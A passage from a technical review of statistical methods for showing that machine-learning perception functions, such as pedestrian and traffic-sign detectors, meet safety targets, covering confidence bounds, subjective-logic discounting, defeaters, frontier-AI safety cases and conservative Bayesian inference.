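The sum, about 14 in 10,000, is well above the achieved risk. Applying the same ODD weights to the measured rates, without an allowance for sampling error, gives 3.8 in 10,000. Most of the difference between these two figures comes from rainy nights, where two failures in 200 encounters are compatible with a failure probability of nearly 4 per cent. If the developers collect ten times the data in the same mix of conditions and failures occur at the expected rate, the weighted bound falls to 5.8 in 10,000, and the detector is still correctly rejected.

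This bound can still be too low if the test encounters within a condition do not represent that condition in operation. For example, the 200 rainy-night encounters may all come from well-lit main roads, while people also cross unlit side streets. The bound also depends on the assumed ODD shares. With the earlier range of 0.5 to 3 per cent for rainy nights, the developers have to use 3 per cent, which raises the bound to about 17 in 10,000.

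### Assuming a worst case instead of a mix

Developers who don't trust their list of conditions can instead assume that no input is more than four times as frequent in operation as in testing, or P(i) ≤ 4 × Q(i) for every input i. The achieved risk, the sum of P(i) × f(i), then cannot exceed four times the failure probability on the test mix. Multiplying the pooled bound by four gives 14.4 in 10,000, nearly the same as the weighted sum. This calculation doesn't require the ODD shares or the number of failures in each condition.

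The factor of four is just large enough to account for rainy nights, which make up 2 per cent of encounters in operation but 0.5 per cent in the test. It doesn't cover any further mismatch within that group. If the rainy-night tests included too few people in dark coats, those encounters would be more than four times as frequent in operation as in the test. No factor is large enough to cover something that never occurs in the tests, such as an unforeseen reflection, because any multiple of zero is zero.

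The National Academies propose something similar as a research task. They want public datasets that divide a task into scenarios, state how severe the harm in each could be, and provide a range of possible distributions over the scenarios. Developers would have to keep the risk below the tolerance for every distribution. The National Academies warn that a single model designed for all the distributions may be extremely conservative and perform poorly, so they suggest also studying models that adapt during operation.

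He and colleagues assume the worst case only for some variables. Weather does not react to a car, so they assume engineers can estimate its frequency from data. People may change their behaviour in response to the car, so for such variables the researchers suggest assuming the worst that is reasonable given the law and knowledge of the field. The resulting bound is too low if people do something outside that range. He and colleagues also warn that a confidence interval calculated from simulated runs alone may lie below the real rate.

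### Testing the rare condition more

Rainy nights contribute most to the weighted bound, so additional tests there lower it most. If 1,800 more rainy-night encounters bring the total to 2,000, with the expected 20 failures, the bound for that condition falls from 382 to 159 in 10,000, and the overall bound falls from 13.7 to about 9.3 in 10,000. Adding the same number of daytime encounters, with no further failures, would lower the overall bound by only 0.1 in 10,000.

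The developers can also improve the result without more tests. If they divide the 40,000 encounters into 20,000 by day, 10,000 on dry nights and 10,000 on rainy nights, they can expect 2, 5 and 100 failures respectively, and the weighted bound is about 7.8 in 10,000.

Importance sampling extends this idea from a few conditions to individual inputs. Testers choose difficult cases and multiply each result by P(i) / Q(i), the input's frequency in operation divided by its frequency in the test. Betschinske and colleagues describe how test drivers could use it to plan routes with many critical situations. They found no publication that uses especially difficult routes to justify a specific reduction in test distance. Many properties of a route may affect the system, including its curves, traffic and lighting, and the correction requires knowing how often their combinations occur. Overestimating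 the test frequency of a dangerous combination, or underestimating its frequency in operation, makes the corrected risk estimate too low.

### Several routes to the same harm

Developers also have to add up the bounds for different errors that can cause the same injury. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* criticises an example in ISO 21448 that derives a test distance for one hazardous behaviour and ignores all others. The paper gives the example of an automated car behind a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car might follow too closely because it cannot detect the ice properly, or swerve badly when the ice falls. Either behaviour can let the ice hit the car and injure its occupants. If each behaviour passes a test against the full tolerable injury rate, the total injury rate may be almost twice what is tolerable.

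*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* instead adds up the probabilities for all known combinations of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. This may count overlapping cases twice, which only raises the total. But the sum leaves out any combination the engineers have not identified, because the method assumes that only identified combinations cause harm.

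### Tests that use the structure of the network

The methods so far treat the function as a black box. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) also analyse the network itself. Their example is a camera-based function that detects obstacles on the track for an unstaffed freight train. They use the mathematical operations of each layer to divide all possible images into equivalence classes, groups that the network processes in a comparable way. Statistical tests based on these classes then estimate the remaining error probability and give an upper confidence limit for it. The classes are meant to support the claim that the tests have exercised the network thoroughly.

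Testing with random images alone may take a long time to reach every class. By the zero-failure rule, a class that contains one image in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of never appearing among 30,000 random images. One correct answer is good evidence about a whole class only if the network handles the other images in it equally well. If some of those images cause errors and the tests miss them, a limit that relies on this uniformity is too low. The test images also have to resemble what trains encounter, since testers cannot learn from the network's structure how often fog or a fallen tree occurs.

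Peleska and colleagues then calculate the hazard rate for a design with three detection modules, each with two channels. The train accepts a result only if all three modules agree, and otherwise it goes to a safe state. They conclude that cameras alone can keep the rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour on freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They found no reliable published failure probabilities for higher speeds.

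The calculation assumes that the redundant channels fail independently. Suppose that each module overlooks one obstacle in 1,000. If the modules are independent, all three overlook the same obstacle once in a billion cases. If 1 per cent of the misses have a common cause, such as dense fog, that makes all three modules fail, the rate is at least one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Butler and Finelli's objection to combining separately written programs also applies here, because confirming independence at the required level would take the long test that the design was supposed to avoid. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding sensors based on other technologies, such as radar, which is less affected by fog than cameras are.

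### Adding up small regions of the input space

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, carry the division into conditions much further. Their model for classifiers splits the input space into small cells, each small enough that all its inputs should have the same correct label. For every cell, testers estimate two quantities: how often an input in operation falls into it, and on what share of the inputs in it the classifier is wrong. They multiply the two and add up the products:

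probability of misclassification = sum over all cells of (frequency of the cell × share of errors within it)

This is the same calculation as in the worked example, but with a huge number of tiny cells instead of three weather conditions. The evidence for the share of errors comes from robustness tests, in which testers vary an input slightly and check whether the answer changes. Many such tests check only whether any error exists near a given image. Dong and colleagues prefer to measure how common errors are there, because a complex network will almost always have some error somewhere, and some risk is tolerable in every practical application. Their method can find errors on slight variations of an image, which a test set with a single image per cell would miss.

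The method gives either an expected value or a confidence bound. Dong and colleagues tried it on synthetic and standard datasets, a simulated underwater vehicle, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application. They present it as part of a larger argument in which engineers break down the whole system's safety target into requirements for the classifier.

The bound is too low if the estimated frequencies give too little weight to cells in which the classifier does badly. Testers who estimate frequencies from collected data will assign almost no weight to regions where they have no data, so the man carrying a mattress would hardly affect the result, however often the detector misses such people. Labelling errors have a similar effect. If a cell is so large that it includes both pedestrians and empty road, testers may count a missed pedestrian as correct because the answer matches the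 label at the centre of the cell. For ordinary camera images, there are also far too many cells to examine them all, so testers have to take a sample, which can easily omit a few rare cells that contain most of the failures.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures discards information about how close the successful encounters came to failing. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists apply to estimate floods higher than any on record, uses that information. For a car, the relevant quantity might be the time between detecting a pedestrian and the last moment when braking can prevent a collision. A failure occurs when this margin reaches zero.

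Suppose that a different detector completes 40,000 encounters without a failure, and that the margin was shorter than one second in 40 of them. The analysts measure by how much each of these 40 margins fell short of one second. Under fairly general conditions, large shortfalls follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a shortfall exceeds y, given that there is one, is then approximately

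(1 + ξ × y/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) if ξ is zero

The scale σ describes the typical size of a shortfall, and the shape ξ describes how quickly larger shortfalls become rarer. A failure is a shortfall of at least one second. With σ = 0.2 seconds and ξ = 0, the probability that a short margin is a failure is e^(−5), or 0.0067. Short margins occurred in 40 of 40,000 encounters, so the failure probability per encounter is 0.07 in 10,000. The zero-failure rule gives only an upper bound of 0.75 in 10,000, which is more than ten times as high.

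Much of this advantage depends on ξ. If ξ is 0.2 instead of zero and σ is unchanged, the estimate rises to 0.31 in 10,000. With 40 values, the standard error of ξ is about 0.16, which makes it hard to tell 0.2 from zero. A cautious analyst who adds two standard errors to ξ gets about 0.5 in 10,000, not far below the zero-failure bound.

The more serious assumption is that failures are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. Late detections in drizzle may well become collisions in heavy rain. But a detector that does not recognise people in wheelchairs at all will not produce a series of ever shorter margins first. If the tests include no one in a wheelchair, the curve can fit the test data very well while the extrapolated risk is far too low. Betschinske and colleagues consider it easy to quantify how extreme value analysis affects test effort, but their ratings of the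 threats to its validity range from the worst grade to the best.

### Tests that are not independent

The Poisson calculation assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. Tests often violate this assumption. Suppose the original detector's 40,000 encounters come from 400 recording sessions with 100 encounters each. Within a session, the camera, street, weather and light are largely the same, so the detector may miss several pedestrians for the same reason.

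Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between encounters in the same session. It is zero if they are independent and one if they all succeed or fail together. The effective number of tests is then

n / (1 + (s − 1) × ρ)

where s is the number of encounters per session. With ρ = 0.02, the 40,000 encounters are worth about 13,400 independent ones. A correlation of 0.02 looks negligible, but it means that after one miss, any other encounter in that session has about a 2 per cent chance of failing, which is a hundred times the average. Reducing the 8 failures in the same proportion and recalculating the bound raises it from 3.6 to about 5.4 in 10,000, still for the test mix.

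This correction matches a beta-binomial model, in which the failure probability varies from session to session. Betschinske and colleagues report that earlier work used the same model for dependent errors among a car's redundant sensors. The bound is too low if analysts underestimate ρ, and 8 failures are far too few to estimate ρ well.

Developers can avoid estimating ρ by treating each session as a single test. If none of the 400 recorded sessions contains a failure, then at 95 per cent confidence at most 0.75 per cent of all sessions do. Since every encounter in a session with a failure might fail, the bound per encounter is also 0.75 per cent, or 75 in 10,000. If encounters were independent, the bound would be 0.75 in 10,000. Developers could narrow this hundredfold difference by recording more sessions with fewer encounters in each.

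Even this bound requires the sessions to be independent. If the team recorded them all in one city during one winter with the same type of camera, the sessions share conditions that may differ elsewhere. A detector that confuses pedestrians with a kind of street furniture found only in other cities would pass every session. The team would still enter 400 into the formula, and nothing in the recordings would show that the number of independent sessions was smaller.

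## Lowering a measured result for doubts about the evidence

A confidence bound allows for an unlucky sample, but it is calculated as if every recorded pass really was a pass. Engineers who doubt the labels or the choice of test cases can lower the measured result to account for this. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich and the University of York do so with subjective logic, a method of reasoning that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book. Subjective logic separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence.

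### Opinions in subjective logic

An opinion about a claim, such as "the detector finds the pedestrian", consists of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- belief b, the weight of the evidence for the claim
- disbelief d, the weight of the evidence against it
- uncertainty u, the weight that the evidence leaves uncommitted
- the base rate a, the probability that the claim would have without any evidence, usually 0.5 for a yes-or-no claim

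Belief (b), disbelief and uncertainty (u) add up to 1. The expected probability of the claim is b + a × u, where the base rate a is the share of the uncertainty counted in the claim's favour.

Engineers can calculate an opinion from r successes and s failures:

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

The constant W, usually 2, determines how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. After 8 successes and 2 failures, the uncertainty is 0.17 and the expected probability is 75 per cent. After 800 successes and 200 failures, the uncertainty is 0.002 and the expected probability is 79.9 per cent.

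Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success probability is. Its two parameters are r + a × W and s + (1 − a) × W, or r + 1 and s + 1 with the usual settings. The middle 95 per cent of the distribution is the credible interval, and its lower end can serve as a conservative estimate. An opinion with uncertainty u is equivalent to W/u − W observations, which shows how much evidence remains after a doubt has reduced it.

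### Discounting the test results

Test results are the primary evidence. Secondary evidence concerns whether the test results deserve trust, for example a recheck of the labels. If t is the belief that the primary evidence is trustworthy, the usual discounting rule is

new belief = t × b, new disbelief = t × d, new uncertainty = 1 − t × (b + d)

A test known to be faulty has the same effect as one that nobody has checked, because both leave the function's performance uncertain. Doubts about the test are not evidence that the function fails.

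In an invented example, a function has a target of 98 per cent for recall, the share of relevant objects it finds. It passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, so its measured recall is 99.5 per cent. Of 1,000 labels checked, 997 are correct. The engineers have no evidence on whether the test data are representative, but they assume an opinion with belief 0.99 and uncertainty 0.01, which has an expected value of 99.5 per cent.

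Discounting for both doubts lowers the expected recall to 98.76 per cent.

| Evidence considered | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| With the label check | 0.98999 | 0.00497 | 0.00504 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| With representativeness | 0.98009 | 0.00493 | 0.01499 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

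The expected recall stays above the target, but the lower limit falls below it. After both discounts, the 40,000 tests count as only about 131. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, since even an unlimited number with the same pass rate would count as about 132. Better evidence of representativeness would help, because raising the belief in it from 0.99 to about 0.999 would return the lower limit to 98 per cent. Whether the function meets its target therefore depends on this belief, which is the only figure without support.

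The expected recall also depends on the base rate, which is 0.5 here. This amounts to assuming that the function succeeds half the time wherever the evidence is uncommitted. A base rate of 0.9 would raise the expected recall to 99.4 per cent, and a base rate of zero would lower it to 98.0 per cent.

For the pedestrian detector in the worked example, this assumption outweighs the test results. The tolerable risk is 2.5 misses in 10,000 encounters. The detector missed 19 times in 100,000 test encounters, so the expected risk after discounting stays within that limit only if the belief in the test set is at least 0.9999. At 0.999, which most engineers would consider very high, the expected risk is about 7 in 10,000. The method is easier to use with targets near 98 per cent than with the much stricter ones that safety often requires.

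Discounting also lowers a result when the test data already understate performance. A test set with too many rainy nights makes the detector look worse than it is, and discounting for doubts about representativeness would lower the result further. If developers know the mix of conditions, it is better to reweight the results and discount only for doubts that they cannot express as weights.

### Experiments with traffic signs

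Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, applied the method to a network that recognises German traffic signs. They considered a car that drives itself on highways and must hand control back to the driver at roadworks, so a missed construction sign could be dangerous. The network recognised 470 of the 480 images of construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98 per cent. The 95 per cent interval, allowing only for the number of images, was 95.6 to 99.1 per cent.

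They then lowered this result to account for calibration, which is how closely the network's confidence scores match its actual success rate. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). This reduced the lower limit to 94 per cent, which they recommend as a conservative estimate of recall.

The published calculation gives the uncertainty about calibration as 0.0002, but its own formula gives 2/482, or about 0.004. Recalculating with 0.004 gives a lower limit of about 94.3 per cent, so the recommendation still holds. The printed value gives a limit of about 95 per cent, which is also the figure in Fraunhofer's own summary, *machine learning metrics as indicator for ai safety*.

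It is less clear whether calibration belongs in this calculation. Herd and Burton argue that a badly calibrated model may misclassify images and so bias the count of hits and misses, but the ten misses in the test already include any such errors. A network's recall can be measured correctly even if its confidence scores are misleading. In that case, the discount penalises the same weakness twice or penalises one that does not affect recall.

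The third step concerned coverage, the share of listed combinations of conditions, such as fog with a wet road, that the dataset contains. Herd and Burton tried several values for coverage rather than measuring it. The lower limit stayed at 94 per cent with 99.9 per cent coverage, but fell to 91 per cent with 99 per cent coverage and to 70 per cent with 90 per cent. The calculation treats all missing combinations alike, although one that almost never occurs affects the achieved risk much less than a common one.

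In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) extended the traffic-sign example to the whole safety contract. Their calculation combines three opinions: that the assumptions hold, that the function keeps its guarantees when they hold, and that the system remains safe when they do not. The second opinion came from 500 recognised and 10 missed signs, with a lower limit of 96.4 per cent. The researchers had no measurements for the assumptions, which included a working camera and permitted weather, so they used the verbal judgement "very likely true with high confidence". A standard scale converts this to belief 0.874, disbelief 0.051 and uncertainty 0.075. They assumed no knowledge of how the system behaves when the assumptions fail, so the third opinion had an uncertainty of 1.

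The lower limit for the overall claim was 89.6 per cent. Most of the drop from 96.4 per cent comes from the assumptions and the missing safeguards, which more images of traffic signs would not address. A tested monitor that switches the function off when the camera is dirty would reduce the drop.

### A separate estimate for each situation

A discount for representativeness lowers one overall figure but does not show which situations have little evidence. *CUBICS*, from August 2026, keeps a separate opinion for each situation and updates it with observations from testing or operation. If the situation is uncertain, each observation counts partly towards each possible situation, in proportion to its probability. For example, if the system assigns a probability of 0.8 to rain and 0.2 to dry weather, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

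The researchers first tried the method on an imaginary perception function whose true failure rates they had set. They defined eight situations by combining rain, wind and time of day. The estimates started from complete uncertainty and came close to the true values after 5,000 simulated cycles, though the intervals for rare situations remained wider. This mainly confirms that the calculation works, because the simulated failures followed the method's assumptions exactly and the current situation was always known.

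In the second experiment, the researchers trained YOLOv12-Large, a published object detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They then counted how many of the people in the 10,000 validation images the detector found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
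| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

A distant, half-hidden person counts as much in these figures as someone directly ahead, so they are not rates of dangerous misses. They do show how the detector performed in fog, which can't be seen from the pooled recall, although the fog result is based on only 22 people. The researchers suggest restricting the detector's use in such conditions or collecting more data there.

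Combining the separate opinions into an overall one again gave an expected recall of 65.3 per cent, but the uncertainty was 21 times as high as in the pooled calculation, equivalent to having about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. The expected value was presumably unchanged because the frequencies of the situations came from the same images as the test results. Correcting for an unrepresentative mix of situations would require frequencies from the ODD.

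The experiment also shows how much sparse results depend on the base rate. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for foggy dawn or dusk from 21.7 to 28.3 per cent but left the estimate for clear days almost unchanged. The validation images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. *CUBICS* puts the expected recall for that situation at 33 per cent with an uncertainty of 0.67, whereas a simple count would give zero. Most of that 33 per cent comes from the base rate, so it is little evidence of how well the detector finds trucks in fog.

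Errors in identifying the situation are more serious than the researchers suggest. They moved up to half of the clear-day observations into bad-weather situations and found that the estimates for bad weather became too optimistic. They reported that the uncertainty increased, and concluded that such errors weaken the benefit of separate estimates rather than create false precision. But the uncertainty should have decreased, because its formula gives a lower value whenever observations are added. Moving 1 per cent of the clear-day observations (42 people) into the fog group of 22 would raise the estimated recall in fog from 25 to about 50 per cent and reduce the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03, so the estimate would be too high but appear better supported.

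*CUBICS* assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays constant, so old observations keep their full weight even if the model's performance has since changed. As with any division of the ODD, each added condition multiplies the number of situations, and the overall result does not account for conditions that nobody listed.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same idea of updating to the assurance argument. It starts from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, under which an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and objective data support the evidence. Observations in service can undermine the data's support for the evidence years after release, for example by showing that the test images no longer resemble the streets.

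### Defeaters

Many doubts do not come with a count of successes and failures. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim may be false or its supporting argument may fail. A defeater for the claim that the test images represent the ODD might be that all the rainy-night images come from well-lit main roads.

Searching for defeaters is central to Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. As Herd and colleagues describe it, assessors first ask whether the evidence and logic justify the claim, then look for doubts and try to resolve them, and finally consider the risk from those that remain. In the example, the developers could refute the defeater by producing images from unlit streets, or accept it by collecting such images or excluding those streets from the ODD. If they do neither, they must explain why the remaining doubt is tolerable.

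An argument written only to support its conclusion is prone to confirmation bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends a dialectical method, in which challengers are explicitly assigned to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. It recommends that some challengers come from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

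Waymo's school-bus recall shows what a challenger might contribute. A challenger to the claim that the software correction had solved the problem could have raised the defeater that a car might still pass a bus for an unrelated reason. This happened in January 2026, after the remote assistant gave a wrong answer. The defeater is easy to state in hindsight, and no procedure guarantees that someone would have thought of it beforehand. But a challenger only had to ask what else could make the car drive on, without estimating a probability.

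Herd and Burton describe a method by Goodenough and colleagues that records how many of the known defeaters developers have eliminated. If they have eliminated three out of five, the result is 3/5, but this does not mean 60 per cent confidence. A remaining defeater may be trivial, or it may be enough on its own to make the claim false. A team that searches less thoroughly also finds fewer defeaters, so it can eliminate all of them sooner.

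Barrett and colleagues decide which defeaters to investigate first by considering how much each could reduce confidence in the top-level claim, whether it threatens the argument's logic, how likely it is to be correct, and how much work it would take to resolve.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Their example is an inability argument, an argument that a model is incapable of causing a certain harm, in this case serious cyberattacks. The first main part of the argument is that the model would not make conventional attackers more capable in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

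Barrett and colleagues calculated how confidence in the parts of an argument affects confidence in the whole, using a fragment of a safety case with seven components that all had to be true. One method multiplies the seven probabilities, which assumes independence. The other adds the probabilities that each component is false and subtracts the sum from 1. By either method, 95 per cent confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. If confidence in each component were only 95 per cent, overall confidence would be 70 per cent by the first method and 65 per cent by the second. A complete safety case has many more components. They note that separate lines of argument for the same claim might improve the result.

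They expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve where it depends on judgements about future events. The 1,000 labels checked in the recall example came from a known set, but nobody has a list of all the realistic settings in which attackers might use a model, so those settings can't be sampled in the same way.

Barrett and colleagues obtained probabilities with a variant of the Delphi method, a structured procedure for collecting expert estimates, using language models in place of the experts. They value this variant because others can repeat it and inspect the reasoning. The estimates can still be wrong, because models trained on similar data may make the same errors about what attackers can do.

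Developers can also be more confident in a claim if they weaken it. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that harm above a stated amount has at most a stated probability. The second claim is easier to support. Confidence in the argument is separate from the probability stated in the claim, just as a forecaster's record is separate from the chance of sunshine in a forecast. A developer who reports 95 per cent confidence must therefore also state how much risk the claim allows.

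Searching for defeaters and using outside challengers are easier to apply to frontier AI than the numbers are. Barrett and colleagues found confidence hard to quantify, but reported that trying to do so can improve a safety case by drawing attention to its weak points. They also noted that frontier AI has no equivalent of the car and aircraft standards that specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires.

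### Criticism of quantified confidence

The discounts are themselves judgements. In the recall example, the engineers assume a figure for representativeness, and in the second traffic-sign study a scale turned a phrase into three numbers. Leaving the discount out is also a judgement, since it amounts to assuming that the test data represent operation perfectly. A reviewer can at least dispute a written figure. But developers who know the target can work backwards to the figure they need, as the calculation with a belief of 0.999 shows. Having an independent reviewer set the discounts before seeing the test results would remove that temptation.

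The rules for combining evidence can also produce implausible results. In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example against Dempster's rule, which comes from an older theory of evidence that subjective logic partly builds on. One doctor gives a patient a 99 per cent probability of meningitis and a 1 per cent probability of a brain tumour. Another gives the same patient a 99 per cent probability of concussion and a 1 per cent probability of a brain tumour. Combining the two opinions with Dempster's rule discards the conflicting diagnoses and gives the tumour a probability of 100 per cent, although both doctors considered it very unlikely. As Herd and Burton report, Jøsang replies that the rule is meant for combining constraints and that people have applied it to the wrong situations. Subjective logic therefore has different rules for different situations.

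An engineer still has to choose the right rule for combining confidence in the parts of an argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) distinguishes arguments that need all their parts, arguments in which any one part is enough, and the fusion of several sources of evidence for the same claim. Fusing independent sources reduces uncertainty, so if two teams evaluate the same 1,000 recordings and an engineer fuses their reports as independent, the calculated uncertainty falls by about half even though nobody has collected new data.

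A result in the study by Herd and colleagues shows how hard such effects can be to notice. They report an expected probability of 98 per cent for their overall claim, although they knew nothing about what happens when the assumptions fail. Their table gives an expected probability of 91.1 per cent that the assumptions hold, 97.9 per cent that the function succeeds if they hold, and 50 per cent that it succeeds if they fail. Combining these by ordinary probability gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or 93.6 per cent. The published figure requires a base rate of about 0.98 for the overall claim, which in effect assumes that the function works almost as well with a faulty camera as with a sound one. The lower limit of 89.6 per cent reflects the uncertainty, but a manager who sees only the expected value would not learn of it.

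A figure such as 98.76 per cent also suggests more precision than the inputs have. Herd and colleagues, citing a 2017 investigation by Graydon and Holloway, write that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it computes, and that doubts about the evidence therefore need to become part of the argument. Herd and Burton call for empirical work on how well their distributions capture statistical uncertainty. Such work could compare discounted estimates for many functions with the functions' later performance and count how often the true recall lay within the 95 per cent interval. Neither traffic-sign study made that comparison. Until someone does, the calculation is more useful for finding which doubt affects a result most than for showing that a function meets its acceptance criterion.

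## Conservative claims from prior confidence and failure-free operation

Before a car drives its first test mile, its developers already have design reviews, simulator results and perhaps a verified emergency-braking monitor. A Bayesian calculation can include this evidence, which the zero-failure rule leaves out. The assessor states how plausible each possible failure probability is before the test (the prior), then uses the test results to update that judgement (giving the posterior). But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the parts they invented can determine the result.

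Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere developed conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which requires the assessor to state only a partial prior belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that a function meets its target. Many prior distributions are consistent with that belief, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

### From a partial belief to a number

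*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The original requirement allowed the reactor's software protection system to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection. It was never clear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how they handled their remaining doubt.

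Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y. The worst prior puts the probability 1 − x exactly at y and the remaining x at certain failure. The expected failure probability is then

y × (1 − x) + x

To claim one failure in 1,000 on this basis, the assessor needs 99.91 per cent confidence that the true failure probability is at most one in 10,000. Testing removes most of this pessimism, because a system that always fails cannot pass a test. With 99 per cent confidence in a limit of 5 in 10,000, the expected failure probability is about 105 in 10,000 before testing and 5.7 in 10,000 after 50 failure-free demands. It never falls below 5 in 10,000, however many demands follow, because the worst-case prior gives no probability to values below the stated limit.

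### Confidence in perfection

That floor disappears if the assessor believes, with probability θ, that the system has no faults and will never fail. The remaining probability 1 − θ belongs to systems that fail with some unknown probability z. After n failure-free demands, the expected failure probability is

(1 − θ) × z × (1 − z)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − z)ⁿ)

The assessor now looks for the worst z. A system with a large z would almost certainly have failed during the test, and one with a tiny z adds little risk, so the worst value lies in between. Dropping the second term of the denominator can only raise the result, and it leaves z × (1 − z)ⁿ as the only part that depends on z. This product is largest at z = 1/(n + 1), where it is just below 1/(e × n), with e ≈ 2.718. Therefore

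expected failure probability ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ × e × n)

With n = 10,000, the limit is about 4 in a million for θ = 0.9 and 37 in a million for θ = 0.5. The zero-failure rule gives 300 in a million for the same test, but that is a 95 per cent confidence bound, not an expected value, so it is not directly comparable with the other two figures.

Some systems could plausibly be perfect. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who knows that a system has a very simple function and design, and who has formal evidence that it is correct. A pedestrian detector has none of these advantages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors, and a later benchmark from 27 cities on which strong neural networks still missed people. Salako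 and Muhammad therefore have the assessor exclude failure probabilities below a small positive limit.

Ignoring this advice can make the result badly wrong. The detector in the worked example has an achieved risk of 3.7 in 10,000, so it has about a 2.5 per cent chance of completing 10,000 encounters without a miss. If it did, an assessor who had been 90 per cent sure that it was perfect would put the expected risk at 4 in a million, about 90 times too low.

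Belief that a system is free of faults also matters when tests may not be independent. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), assuming independence can give an assessor the most optimistic confidence that the stated beliefs permit. If the assessor allows for correlation, a long run without failures can eventually reduce confidence in a bound. One explanation is that a very long run may be evidence that successes come in streaks rather than that failures are rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence does not fall in this way for a reactor protection system that the assessor considers 70 per cent likely to be free of faults. An assessor of a learned function cannot rely on such a belief to prevent the fall in confidence.

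### A target above zero

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers automated vehicles and replaces perfection with an engineering target ε, a very low but positive failure rate. Before road testing, the assessor states a confidence θ that the car meets this target. The developers want to claim a less strict failure rate p.

If no failure occurs, the worst prior puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, since cars only slightly worse than the claim are the hardest to expose. Each failure-free mile slightly raises the odds that the claim is true. To reach confidence c, the car must drive approximately

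n = ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε)

miles without a failure. Zhao and colleagues apply this to deaths. US drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the target is a hundredth of that. The claim is that the car is no worse than human drivers, with 95 per cent confidence.

| Basis of the claim | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% prior confidence in the target | 69 million |
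| Zero-failure rule, no prior | 275 million |
| 10% prior confidence in the target | 476 million |

The 69 million miles add less confidence than the table suggests, because most of the final confidence was there at the start. They raise it from 90 to 95 per cent, which roughly doubles the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1. An assessor who started at 95 per cent would need no test miles, and one who started below about 49 per cent would need more than the zero-failure rule requires.

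So the claim depends on whether 90 per cent confidence that a new car is a hundred times safer than human drivers can be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that met their targets, although a company with its first driverless car has no long record of similar systems to consult. They also suggest adding evidence from simulation and from simple safety subsystems. Dong and colleagues offer their cell-by-cell estimate of a classifier's errors as another source.

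The same formula shows how a mistaken prior can make a pedestrian detector with too high a risk more likely to pass its test. Suppose the assessors are 90 per cent confident that the detector misses at most 0.5 pedestrians in 10,000, and want 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than the tolerable 2.5. They then need about 3,700 encounters without a miss instead of 12,000. A detector with an achieved risk of 3.7 in 10,000 has a 25 per cent chance of passing the shorter test, compared with about 1 per cent for the longer one.

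Requirements for farm or factory vehicles can be far less strict. If the claim is one failure in 1,000 miles and the target is one in 10,000, strong prior confidence reduces the test to under 1,000 miles, about a third of what the zero-failure rule requires. No amount of failure-free driving supports a claim stricter than the target, because the stated belief provides no basis for one.

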